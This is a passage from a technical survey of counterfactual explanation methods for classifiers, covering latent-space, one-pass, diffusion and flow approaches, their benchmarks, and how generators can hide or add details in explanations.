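The direct search also changed the client's marital status. Joshi and colleagues call its proposals unrealistic, since a client who paid 80 is unlikely to pay 6,010. REVISE spread the change over a median of nine features, compared with two for the direct search. But they acknowledge that its result for the neural network is contradictory, because the latest bill is larger than the largest bill in six months. A decoder can break an exact rule like this because it learns approximate patterns. The fall in months overdue is also poor advice, because a client cannot change the past.

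A result in their appendix is more worrying. When they varied λ from 0.00001 to 10 for the linear classifier, the average distance between the original and final records stayed at about 3,607, while the average movement in the latent space grew about seventyfold. The most likely explanation is that most of the distance was there before the search began, because the decoder did not rebuild the original records exactly. The toy decoder has the same weakness. If an applicant had an income of 40 and a debt of 12, no code would reproduce both numbers, so the recourse would include a change that came only from the decoder. Comparing the final record with the rebuilt original would isolate the change made by the search.

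The decoder matters less when the aim is to compare two classifiers. Joshi and colleagues trained one hair-colour classifier on ordinary photographs of celebrities and another on a biased set in which all the black-haired people were men and all the blond people were women. They then used REVISE with each classifier to turn black hair blond and blond hair black. A separate gender classifier changed its prediction significantly more often for the faces made with the biased classifier. Both sets of faces came from the same decoder, which suggests that the difference came from the hair-colour classifiers.

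### A simpler search

In *Latent-CF*, Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) removed most of these components to see how well a basic latent search would do. Their method uses an ordinary autoencoder and moves the code along the gradient until the classifier's probability for the decoded image is close to a target, usually the decision boundary of 0.5. Because there is no distance penalty, only the starting point and the early stop keep the result near the original.

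The method was tested against four others on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s. Three of the competing methods changed the pixels by gradient descent, and the fourth was the prototype-guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise.

| Method | Realism score | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 0.098 | 77.5% | 0.35 |
| Pixel search, values kept in range | 0.111 | 48.7% | 0.40 |
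| Pixel search, distance weighted by typical spread | 0.117 | 38.4% | 0.36 |
| Prototype-guided search | 0.133 | 16.8% | 15.40 |
| Latent-CF | 0.135 | 24.2% | 1.13 |

Latent-CF's score was very close to the 0.137 for real images. Latent-CF was also almost 14 times as fast as the prototype-guided search, although it changed more pixels. When Balasubramanian and colleagues raised the target probability above 0.5, the pixel searches produced less realistic images, while Latent-CF's results stayed fairly stable.

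However, the realism score measures how common each pixel's brightness is at that position among images of the target class, then averages over the pixels, so it does not check whether the pixels together form a digit. The benchmark also leaves out REVISE, so it cannot show how much the distance penalty helps.

### Fitting a decision tree to the codes

A latent space can also supply realistic examples for a simpler model to learn from. LIME explains how a classifier labels an image by fitting a linear model to the classifier's responses to copies of the image with parts hidden. These copies look unlike anything in the training data. ABELE, introduced in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020), replaces them with images decoded from the latent space.

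ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder, which has a discriminator as well as an encoder and decoder. The discriminator is a network that learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from a chosen distribution. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, which leaves fewer gaps in the latent space. The codes are very short: four numbers for a handwritten digit, eight for a picture of clothing and 16 for a small colour photograph.

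To explain an image, ABELE encodes it and generates many nearby codes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. It discards codes that the discriminator scores below 0.5, decodes the rest and labels the resulting images with the black box. Only some of these labels match the original image's label. ABELE then fits a decision tree that predicts the labels from the codes.

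For an image of a 9, the tree might yield the rule "first number above 0.3 and third number below 1.2". ABELE also looks for rules that lead to another label, using the paths through the tree that break the fewest of these conditions. A reader couldn't interpret these rules because the numbers in a code have no stated meaning, so ABELE draws new random codes that satisfy the rules and shows the decoded pictures. Pictures that follow the rule for the original label are exemplars, and those that follow a rule for another label are counterexemplars.

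For one 9, one of the exemplars was almost a 4 but still had a closed loop. In the counterexemplars, a gap at the top of the loop made the digit a 4, and too thin a lower part made it a 7.

The explanation also includes a saliency map, which marks the areas of the image that mattered. For each pixel, ABELE subtracts every exemplar from the original image and takes the median difference. Values near zero mark areas that the exemplars share with the original, such as the leg of the 9, while large values mark areas that can change without changing the label. But the differences also include the autoencoder's errors. Its reconstructions of digits it had not seen in training were typically off by about 44 brightness levels, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

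The pictures depend on how well the tree matches the black box, because the final step checks new codes against the tree's rules and the discriminator without querying the black box again. Guidotti and colleagues therefore measured fidelity, the share of neighbours for which the tree gives the same label as the black box. They compared it with the fidelity of LIME's linear model on digits, clothing and colour photographs. ABELE did better on all three when the black box was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. LIME did slightly better when the black box was a neural network. In both cases, ABELE's scores varied much less from image to image.

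Guidotti and colleagues conclude that ABELE's local model is the more faithful of the two. Their results support this for random forests but not for neural networks. The two methods also generate different neighbours, so a higher score may partly reflect neighbours that are easier to predict.

ABELE's saliency maps were stable too. When the researchers added noise to digits without changing the neural network's label, ABELE's maps scored 0.38 and LIME's 1.49 on a measure of how much the maps changed. They attribute this to the autoencoder, which can remove noise from images. A stable map is therefore weak evidence that the black box is stable. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) later applied ABELE to medical images.

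### Training a network to give the answer directly

REVISE, Latent-CF and ABELE start a new search for every input. A one-pass generator instead learns in advance to turn any input into a counterfactual. A recent example for tabular data is *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026), which is built from a variational autoencoder.

FCx trains an autoencoder to change its input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder learns to rebuild it. For each training record, FCx sets the target to the opposite of the label the classifier predicts. The encoder receives this target and the features that a person could change, and the decoder outputs new values for those features. FCx copies fixed features, such as race, from the original record. It then adjusts the autoencoder, but not the classifier, to reduce a loss with seven parts.

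| Part of the loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Validity | Missing the target label, or reaching it by too small a margin |
| Proximity | Distance from the original record |
| Sparsity | Changes to many features |
| Hard causal rules | Breaking a rule that a person has written, such as "age cannot fall" |
| Soft causal rules | Features varying together when a causal graph does not link them, or failing to do so when it does |
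| Local outlier factor | Codes in regions with fewer neighbours than the regions around them |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Codes that stray from the standard bell curve |

An algorithm estimates the causal graph from the data before training starts. In one version of the hard rules, age cannot fall. The other version adds the rule that a person who gains education must also get older. For data on law students, the rules concern an entrance-exam score and the tier of the school instead.

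Markou and colleagues report that all of FCx's counterfactuals were valid on four data sets. On Folktables, a large set of census records, 84 per cent of them satisfied the rule about age and education, compared with 40 per cent for REVISE. FCx had an advantage on this measure because REVISE was not given the rule. Removing the soft causal rules reduced FCx's score to 71 per cent, which suggests that the estimated graph helped.

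A penalty makes violations less common but does not rule them out, although Markou and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing feasibility. On Adult, another set of census records, 25 per cent of the counterfactuals from the version trained on the age rule broke that rule by making the person younger. A simple check on the output could catch this error, since the rule is already written down.

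Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data*, warn that when other one-pass generators copy the fixed features back, the combined record may be unlike any real one. They search over the features directly, which makes it easy to hold some fixed, and use the latent space only to estimate whether a candidate is typical of the target class. However, their encoder is also part of the classifier, so their method explains a classifier built for the purpose.

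### Giving each class its own part of the latent space

The autoencoder in REVISE learns what records look like but not which ones the classifier approves. The search therefore has to find the approved region itself, and it may give two nearly identical applicants very different advice. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building the classifier's labels into the latent space.

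Their autoencoder assigns each label its own clusters of codes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. It trains on the classifier's predicted labels rather than the true ones because the aim is to explain the classifier. In the experiments on tabular data, each label had five clusters. The centre of each cluster decodes to a typical member of the class.

The search method, LAPACE, then needs no gradient from the classifier. It draws a straight line from the applicant's code to each centre of the approved class, decodes points along the line and asks the classifier to label them. The points are

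(1 − τ) × applicant's code + τ × centre

where τ runs from 0 to 1. A person can choose the first point that the classifier approves, which is close to their own record, or a later one that is more typical of approved people.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on four data sets, with a random forest and a neural network for each. The classifiers gave every decoded centre the intended label, as did classifiers retrained on different selections of the data. LAPACE's counterfactuals had the best plausibility scores of the eight variants and methods compared. When the researchers imposed five random constraints on each input, LAPACE always found a valid counterfactual that met them. A comparison method that used real records succeeded for 74 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the data, the classifier and the version of the method.

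LAPACE is also perfectly stable when it returns the centres, because every applicant gets the same five. These endpoints describe the approved class and contain nothing specific to the applicant. The first approved point on each path is more specific to the applicant, but retrained classifiers are less likely to approve it.

The autoencoder also handles categorical features less well than numerical ones. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic records generated by the autoencoder and compared them with classifiers trained on real records. Accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points on data with only numerical features, but by about 13 points on the Adult dataset, which has many categorical features.

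### Categories that have no halfway point

Gradient searches have trouble with categories because there is no small step from one category to another. For example, a loan term of 36 or 60 months might appear in the data as (1, 0) or (0, 1). Trying every combination of categories quickly becomes impossible as their number grows.

Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025) solve this in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* by allowing mixtures of categories during the search. Their method, TDCE, adds noise to the original record, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the record towards the target class. The loan term can be a mixture such as (0.7, 0.3), which the gradient can adjust gradually. At the end, the method picks the category with the largest share.

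The temperature, τ, controls how blended the categories are. Ignoring the random noise it adds, the method raises each share to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The mixture stays at (0.7, 0.3) when τ = 1, becomes about (0.84, 0.16) when τ = 0.5, and is almost exactly (1, 0) when τ = 0.1. A low temperature gives more realistic categories, but the gradient may vanish or become erratic, so the search starts at a higher temperature and lowers it over time.

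The comparison with REVISE used the Adult data, records of law students, and two sets of lending records. The error ratio comes from Van Looveren and Klaise, and a value below 1 means that a counterfactual resembles its new class more than its old one.

| Data | Valid, REVISE | Valid, TDCE | Error ratio, REVISE | Error ratio, TDCE | Seconds per 100, REVISE | Seconds per 100, TDCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
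| Lending Club | 99% | 99% | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 80% | 99% | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Adult | 58% | 94% | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Law students | 61% | 99% | 1.56 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

TDCE did at least as well on every measure here, but REVISE's results depend so heavily on the set-up that a single benchmark is a poor guide to how often it succeeds. Markou and colleagues ran REVISE from the same software library and found that 100 per cent of its counterfactuals for law students were valid, compared with 61 per cent here. The classifiers differed, and the data may have too.

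CounterNet, a one-pass generator, was the fastest method in the comparison, taking 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per 100 records. It is trained together with the classifier, so it cannot explain a classifier that already exists.

Zhang and colleagues criticise REVISE and similar methods for relying on a "black-box latent space". TDCE avoids the latent space by working on the features directly, but its diffusion model is also an opaque network that can influence the explanation. In the Lending Club data, the classifier's decisions depended mainly on the applicant's credit score and little on the loan term. The competing methods tended to leave the term unchanged, but TDCE changed it until the mix of terms matched the target class, which Zhang and colleagues count as a strength. The resulting counterfactuals are more realistic, but a reader could easily conclude from them that the loan term mattered more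 to the classifier than it did.

### What "black box" means for each method

All these methods aim to explain black boxes, but they need different kinds of access to the classifier.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | When it needs it |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | Gradients | During every search |
| Latent-CF | Gradients | During every search |
| TDCE | Gradients | During every search |
| FCx | Gradients | While the generator trains |
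| ABELE | Predicted labels | For every image it explains |
| LAPACE | Predicted labels | To label the training data and to test points on each path |

Calculating a gradient normally requires the classifier's internal weights. For gradient-based methods, "black box" therefore means a model that is too complex to understand, even though the user has a copy of it. These methods also cannot explain random forests, whose outputs change in jumps and so give no useful gradient. ABELE and LAPACE can explain random forests, as well as closed models that outsiders can only query.

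Even then, the user needs data to train the generator. REVISE and Latent-CF use the classifier's own training data, while Guidotti and colleagues trained ABELE's autoencoder on images from the test sets. A bank has such data and an auditor might obtain it, but an applicant who was refused a loan usually doesn't have the data and can't query the model without limit.

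## How do image generators show what would change a classifier's answer?

Counterfactuals depend more on the generator for photographs than for loan records. The generator has to produce the changed image and keep the search from returning an adversarial example.

An early method, Progressive Exaggeration (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019), trains a generative adversarial network to edit a photograph so that the classifier's score shifts by a requested amount, such as "raise the smiling score by 0.2". The network is penalised when the score for the new image misses the requested value. Increasing the shift step by step produces a series of pictures in which the smile gradually widens. DiVE (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) looks for several different changes in the codes of a variational autoencoder. It can also block changes to the parts of the code that affect the classifier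 most. With a smile classifier, blocking changes to the smile may reveal that the classifier also responds to the person's sex.

DiVE's pictures were not very realistic. The Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of realism, compares generated and real images using a pretrained network's features, and lower values are better. In a comparison on smiling faces in *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), DiVE scored 107.0 and DiME, the first diffusion method, scored 18.1.

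### Removing noise with the classifier's guidance

DiME comes from *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). To turn a serious face into a smiling one, it works roughly like this:

1. The method mixes the photograph with random noise. The noisy image is √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The mixing stops at a middle level, where the general layout of the face survives but fine detail does not.
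2. The diffusion model removes the noise to produce a clean version.
3. The classifier scores the clean version for "smiling", and the computer calculates which small changes would raise the score.
4. The method returns to the noisy image, removes a little of the noise and shifts the image slightly in that direction.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, then tests the label. If the classifier still says "serious", the search continues.

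Step 2 is needed because the classifier learned from clean photographs, so its response to a noisy one is unreliable. It also requires a lot of computation. If 60 steps of noise removal remain, the first clean version takes 60 steps, the next takes 59, and so on, for a total of 1,830. A later version, FastDiME, is much faster because it estimates each clean image in a single step. However, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *FiRe* that these estimates are of lower quality and can make the classifier's guidance unstable.

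*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) starts from an adversarial attack instead. Its method, ACE, changes an image's pixels to flip the classifier's label. As *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) explains, ACE adds a limited amount of noise to the changed image and then removes it with a diffusion model before passing the result to the classifier. The gradient passes back through both the classifier and this filtering step. At the end, ACE resets parts of the picture to their original pixels and uses the diffusion model to smooth the transitions.

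This defeats a typical attack because the noise hides the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model, which restores what real photographs usually contain, does not bring it back. For example, if the attack shifts every pixel by 0.007, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the filter uses a = 0.9, mixing shrinks the shift to about 0.0066 and adds noise with a typical size of 0.32, almost 50 times larger. A wider smile survives because it changes many neighbouring pixels by a large amount.

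### What the filter removes from the evidence

The filter tests whether a change looks natural, not whether the classifier relies on it. If most of the smiling faces in a training set came from one camera, and the classifier learned to recognise that camera's faint noise, the smallest change that flips its answer would be a little of this noise. Showing the noise would be an accurate explanation, but the filter would probably erase it, and the search would continue until it found another change that flips the label, such as a wider smile. The user would see only the smile and conclude that the classifier relies on the mouth.

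Some methods also use a second classifier. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use one trained to resist adversarial attacks, because its gradients lead to more meaningful changes. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) explain in *CounterFlow* that when the two classifiers' gradients point in different directions, the method turns the robust classifier's gradient until it lies within a fixed angle of the other's. The picture therefore partly reflects what the robust classifier responds to, even though the user asked about the other one.

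CLEAR, a method by Zeng and colleagues, measures this kind of conflict using a flow model. Flow models are a newer alternative to diffusion models, and they learn which direction to move in at each point on the way from noise to image. At every step, CLEAR compares this direction with the classifier's push. If the flow model's direction is (1, 0) and the classifier's push is (−0.6, 0.8), the −0.6 opposes the flow and the 0.8 is at right angles to it. A method could keep the whole push or remove the opposing part, leaving (0, 0.8). CLEAR removes more of the opposing part when the conflict is stronger.

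Conflicts were frequent, and became more frequent towards the end of the process. On smiling faces, keeping the classifier's whole signal flipped the label for 99.7 per cent of images, and removing all of the opposing part still flipped 95.6 per cent. CLEAR flipped 99.6 per cent and produced more realistic pictures than either. Across its five tasks, it kept between 83 and 89 per cent of the opposing part. A high flip rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of the classifier's signal a method has discarded.

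In CounterFlow, Sevellec and colleagues train a flow model to turn images from one class into similar images from another, with an extra reward when the classifier gives the target label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, every counterfactual got the target label with the reward, and 68.9 per cent did without it. The classifier had sorted the training images into classes, but human labels would have sorted them in much the same way, since the classifier was right about 94.8 per cent of test images. Without the reward, the flow model could change most decisions because it had learned what ships and lorries look like. In most of the examples shown, the label changed early and the remaining steps made the picture more convincing, so the explanation includes changes made after the classifier had already changed its answer.

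### Testing the change on a retrained classifier

Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that a diffusion filter does not remove every adversarial change, since adversarial examples can be realistic too. They therefore train a second classifier, starting from different random weights, to imitate the original's outputs, and test it on the counterfactuals that flipped the original's answer. The non-adversarial rate is the share of these that also flip the second classifier's answer. If 80 out of 100 attempts flip the original and 60 of those also flip the second classifier, the flip rate is 80 per cent and the non-adversarial rate is 75 per cent.

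They compared ACE and DiME with their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). Three of the five tasks below contain a planted shortcut. In one, a copyright tag appears mostly on smiling faces. In another, the classifier should judge the brightness of a square, but the background brightness usually matches it. In the third, all tumour images come from one hospital and all healthy ones from another.

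| Task | ACE, flipped | ACE, non-adversarial | DiME, flipped | DiME, non-adversarial | SCE, flipped | SCE, non-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 81.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 51.0% | 80.4% | 92.0% | 64.1% | 91.0% | 97.8% |
| Smiling, with tag | 34.0% | 55.9% | 88.5% | 12.4% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Square | 3.4% | 100.0% | 31.9% | 28.4% | 100.0% | 96.1% |
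| Tumour tissue | 56.5% | 29.2% | 93.0% | 44.6% | 53.0% | 100.0% |

For the copyright tag, DiME flipped the original classifier in 88.5 per cent of attempts, but only about one in eight of those changes worked on the copy, even though all of them had passed through a diffusion model. A weakness of the measure is that it ignores failed attempts, so ACE could get a perfect score on the square despite flipping only 3.4 per cent of those images.

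SCE uses a diffusion model to filter the changes, as ACE does. The search follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which leads it towards broad trends in the classifier's behaviour. It stops when the original classifier changes its answer. After each step, SCE restores the original pixels wherever it can, to keep the changes to a few areas. To find a second counterfactual, it locks the areas it changed the first time. For one smiling face, the first counterfactual covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the second outlined the face in black without changing the mouth.

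Bender and colleagues removed the components one at a time on the square task. Without the diffusion model, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent, which is good evidence that the diffusion model filters out changes that work only on one set of weights. Without the smoothed copy, SCE changed the classifier's answer for only 2 per cent of images.

The smoothed copy also gives SCE an advantage in the test. SCE looks for changes that affect both the classifier and this copy, and the test uses another imitation of the classifier. This similarity probably explains some of SCE's lead over ACE and DiME.

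A separate measure, gain, avoids this problem. A teacher checks whether each counterfactual changed a feature that should matter. If only a shortcut changed, the image goes into the training data with its original label, so the classifier learns to ignore the shortcut. Gain is the percentage of the classifier's errors that this retraining removes, so a fall in the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent is a gain of 50. SCE's gain was 93.4 on the square, 69.6 on the copyright tag and 22.0 on the tissue images, compared with 0.0, 37.8 and 7.0 for ACE. The teacher was a program that already knew which feature was the shortcut.

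### Starting from the classifier's own features

SCE, like ACE, still relies on a diffusion model that knows nothing about the classifier. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, use the classifier itself as the encoder. Just before its final layer, an image classifier represents each picture as a list of numbers, called features. The boundary between two classes is flat in this space, so it can act like a mirror. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves the features straight towards the boundary and out the other side:

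new features = z − 2k(w · z + b)w

Here z is the original list of features, w and b describe the boundary, with w scaled to length 1, and k sets how far the features move. Suppose an image of a 4 has features (1, 4), and the classifier labels an image "9" if its first feature is above 3. Then w is (1, 0), b is −3 and w · z + b is −2. At k = 0.5 the features become (3, 4), which is on the boundary. At k = 1 they become (5, 4), the reflection of the original point across the boundary, and the confidence in "9" over "4" has risen from 12 to 88 per cent. Drawing a picture for each value of k produces an animation of the change.

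A generator still has to turn the features into pictures. When Chowdhury and colleagues rewarded the generator for staying close to the original image, it learned to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's answer, as an adversarial attack does. They replaced this reward with one based on relative distances. If the new features are twice as far from the original as from a real example of the target class, the new picture's pixels should also be roughly twice as far from the original as from that example. Features near the end of a classifier lack fine detail, so the generator takes extra information from earlier layers. A map of the regions important to the classifier limits where the generator can make changes.

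To detect adversarial changes, they blurred each counterfactual slightly and tested its label again, since blurring should destroy a faint pattern. The table shows the share of images with the target label before and after blurring. PGD is a standard adversarial attack, and C3LT is an earlier counterfactual method that uses an adversarial network.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
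| PGD | 100% → 74% | 100% → 88% | 99% → 99% |
| C3LT | 100% → 79% | 100% → 87% | 99% → 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, first image past the boundary | 100% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |

Mirror-CFE did best on digits and clothing. On blood cells, though, blurring had no effect on an outright attack, so the blur test can fail. Chowdhury and colleagues also looked at examples of their own first images past the boundary, and judged the blood-cell example and two of the three clothing examples to be adversarial. Images of these kinds nevertheless pass the blur test 99 per cent of the time. Further from the boundary, the changes became visible and meaningful, but they also altered more of the picture.

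### Changing one concept at a time

SCE takes about 50 seconds per image to search by gradient through a diffusion model. DiDAE, the method in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), avoids this search. It uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that other systems build on. For faces, this is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. CLIP turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a dictionary splits the list into components such as hair colour or make-up. DiDAE changes one component, and a diffusion model draws the result. A second code preserves details such as background and texture.

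To explain a particular classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear formula that imitates it using CLIP's numbers. Suppose the formula for "blond" is

score = 2 × lightness of hair + 1 × make-up

and both components are −1 for a dark-haired person, giving a score of −3. DiDAE calculates the change in one component that would reverse the score. Raising the lightness of hair from −1 to 2 gives 4 − 1 = 3, and raising make-up from −1 to 5 gives −2 + 5 = 3. Each calculation takes one line, and the two pictures show two separate things that the classifier may be using.

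On the square task, DiDAE produced about 64 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE, but it was less reliable. On blond hair, 42 per cent of its attempts flipped both the original classifier and a retrained copy, compared with 92 per cent for SCE. Its gain was 20.4, slightly below SCE's 23.4. Bender and Morik suggest this was because the diffusion model lost some detail when it encoded the photograph, and because some edits went beyond its training data. For example, if no real face has a make-up value above 1.5, setting it to 5 will give an unpredictable picture.

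*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) addressed both causes in October. The new version records the noise for every step, so it reproduces an unedited photograph exactly. It also keeps each component within the range found in real images. In the example, make-up would stop at 1.5 and the score at −0.5, so the label would stay the same. This limit makes the pictures more realistic, but some single changes can no longer change the classifier's answer. The method's gain on blond hair rose to 35.5.

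The October version can also search a large dictionary for the concepts that a classifier uses. The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few active components out of a large set, here 6,144. DiDAE finds the components that matter in the linear imitation, edits them, generates the resulting images and runs the real classifier on them. An edit counts only if it changes the real classifier's answer and CLIP confirms that the intended component moved in the right direction.

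This check changes the results considerably. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on images in which jets of water revealed the answer. The water-jet component flipped the linear imitation's answer 444 times, and 92 of those edits passed the full check. A component automatically labeled "hertfordshire" flipped it 309 times, which would have ranked it second without the check, but only four of those edits passed.

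The method found a shortcut that nobody had reported in a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, a central view down a receding track. The classifier labelled some empty tracks as freight cars. Retraining on the counterfactuals raised the average accuracy across groups from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. However, the edits often redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so the track may not be the only reason the classifier's answer changed. The explanation also describes the classifier's behaviour in terms of CLIP's concepts, which may not match the ones it uses, because its features come from a different foundation model, DINOv3.

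### Faithful to one classifier, or common to several?

Passing the non-adversarial test shows that two classifiers respond to a change in the same way. This is evidence about the original classifier because the second one was trained on its outputs. If the original relies on a copyright tag, the second probably will too, whereas a classifier trained on better data might not.

But a copy imitates the original only on the images used to train it, and the two can differ on other images. Suppose that, through some accident of training, a tissue classifier reacts to a ruler at the edge of the slide and its copy does not. If a counterfactual removed the ruler and flipped the original's diagnosis, the test would count it as adversarial, even though it would be faithful to the original and a valuable warning to a hospital using that classifier.

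The test can also pass counterfactuals it should reject, because some patterns fool many classifiers trained on the same data. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as necessary but not sufficient for a good counterfactual. If faithfulness means accuracy about the original classifier, the ruler example suggests that passing is not strictly necessary either.

Their results contain signs of the second error. The table compares SCE with the October version of DiDAE, using new runs of both.

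| Task | SCE, non-adversarial | SCE, gain | DiDAE, non-adversarial | DiDAE, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 93.4% | 90.6 | 84.3% | 77.0 |
| Blond hair | 96.5% | 23.4 | 82.7% | 35.5 |
| Tumour tissue | 78.9% | 22.2 | 61.7% | 35.0 |

SCE has the higher non-adversarial rate on all three tasks, but DiDAE's counterfactuals were more useful for repairing the classifier on two of them. The tissue result is uncertain, because DiDAE's gain varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run. For blond hair, in a random sample of 16 faces, SCE often flipped the label by adding masks and textures that do not belong on a face, which may explain why its counterfactuals were less useful. These changes also flipped the copy's label, so they passed the test.

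An older kind of diffusion autoencoder, which has only one direction of change for each classifier, did even worse. Its non-adversarial rate on blond hair was 95.4 per cent, but its average gain was only 5.0. It changed hair colour, make-up and sex together, so the agreement between the two classifiers did not show which of these had mattered.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore give more weight to gain, which they measure on real images not used in training. A meaningless pattern should not improve accuracy on those images, even if it changes every classifier's answer. But gain depends on a teacher that can identify which features should count. In the main comparison, the teacher was another classifier, trained without the shortcut. Gain also scores a batch of counterfactuals as a whole, so a high gain does not guarantee that any particular picture is faithful.

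## What does a learned generator conceal or add?

A generated counterfactual depends both on what the classifier responds to and on what the generator can produce. These two influences are hard to separate in a photograph, but an example with two numbers shows how they combine.

Suppose two temperature sensors sit on the same machine. In every past record the first reading, x₁, equals the second, x₂. Two classifiers use the readings to decide whether to sound an alarm, and each sounds it when its score reaches zero:

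classifier A: x₁ + 3x₂ − 4

classifier B: 3x₁ + x₂ − 4

A and B both give the readings (0.5, 0.5) a score of −2, so neither sounds the alarm. As in the loan example, a direct search using straight-line distance moves each reading in proportion to its weight, reaching (0.7, 1.1) for A and (1.1, 0.7) for B. Comparing the two answers shows that A relies mostly on the second sensor and B mostly on the first.

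A decoder trained on the past records needs a code of only one number, z, because the readings always matched. It turns z into (z, z). Both classifiers score this decoded input at 4z − 4, so the search raises z from 0.5 to 1 and returns the same explanation, (1, 1), for both, although they have opposite weightings.

As long as the sensors agree, the classifiers agree too, and (1, 1) describes either one fairly. The difference between them matters when a sensor fails. If the second sensor sticks at 0.5 while the machine heats up until the first reads 2, A scores 2 + 1.5 − 4 = −0.5 and raises no alarm, while B scores 6 + 0.5 − 4 = 2.5 and raises one. An engineer who had only the latent explanations would have no reason to prefer B.

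### Behaviour the decoder cannot express

The decoder hides the difference between A and B because it can only move both readings together. A's weights, (1, 3), are the sum of a shared part, (2, 2), and a difference, (−1, 1). B's weights, (3, 1), are the same shared part plus (1, −1). A search along the decoder's line responds only to the shared part.

The same thing happens in large networks when the gradient passes back through the decoder. Only the part of the gradient that lies along directions the decoder can produce reaches the code. ABELE uses a code of four numbers for handwritten digits, so a decoded image can move in at most four independent directions from any point, out of a possible 784. A diffusion filter also erases faint camera noise, so the filtered images cannot show how the black-box model responds to that noise.

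Real classifiers can differ as A and B do. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) describes experiments that kept an encoder fixed and varied only the linear classifier on top of it. The counterfactuals changed even though accuracy hardly did. The outcome depended on how close the decision boundary lay to the data and on how much data surrounded the changed point. These experiments are good evidence that similarly accurate classifiers can behave differently under a counterfactual search, but they did not measure how often a decoder would hide the difference.

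### Details that come from the decoder

A third classifier, C, scores 4x₂ − 4 and ignores the first sensor. A direct search from (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.5, 1), but the latent search gives (1, 1) again. The first reading rises because the decoder learned that the readings match, not because it affects C's score.

Image generators add details in the same way. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), standard methods for changing a smile, eye colour or hair often change the clothing or background as well. *LeapFactual* (2025) suggests this is likely because an ordinary generator's codes mix the features that define a class with all the others, so a step that changes the class can change other things too. A viewer who sees a new smile and a new shirt cannot tell whether the classifier responds to shirts. *Generating Medical Image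 Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* suggests that a detail may also be an accident of the optimisation, reflecting neither the classifier nor what the generator has learned about realistic images.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) does not use a classifier. Its method learns which factors two collections of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, share and which are distinctive to each. It then swaps the distinctive factors to turn a healthy image into a diseased one or the reverse. The paper considers leaving out the classifier an advantage because a classifier's biases cannot affect the generated images, but someone checking a classifier for bias needs that bias to be visible.

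Such images could still be mistaken for explanations of a classifier, because an accurate classifier will probably give many of them the intended label. This happened with the images that CounterFlow made without a reward for changing the classifier's answer. A realistic image can therefore change a classifier's answer without showing anything specific to that classifier.

One remedy is to avoid using a separate generator. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) presents a method whose counterfactuals are plausible only if the classifier itself has learned realistic patterns, so an implausible counterfactual suggests a problem with the classifier.

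### Steps without a readable meaning

The distance between two codes depends on which decoder training produces, even among decoders that generate the same data. In the sensor example, the code is the temperature, but another training run might have produced a decoder that turns z into (z³, z³), which generates exactly the same pairs of readings. The starting code would then be about 0.79, and the step to 1 would have a length of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although the readings change by the same amount.

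*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) addresses this by using the decoder's geometry to measure distance in the latent space. In the example, this distance is how far the decoded readings move, which is 0.71 with either decoder. The method is also designed to keep the search near real data, since a search that uses straight-line distance between codes can leave the data manifold. These changes make the length of a step meaningful, but a reader still has to work out what the step represents.

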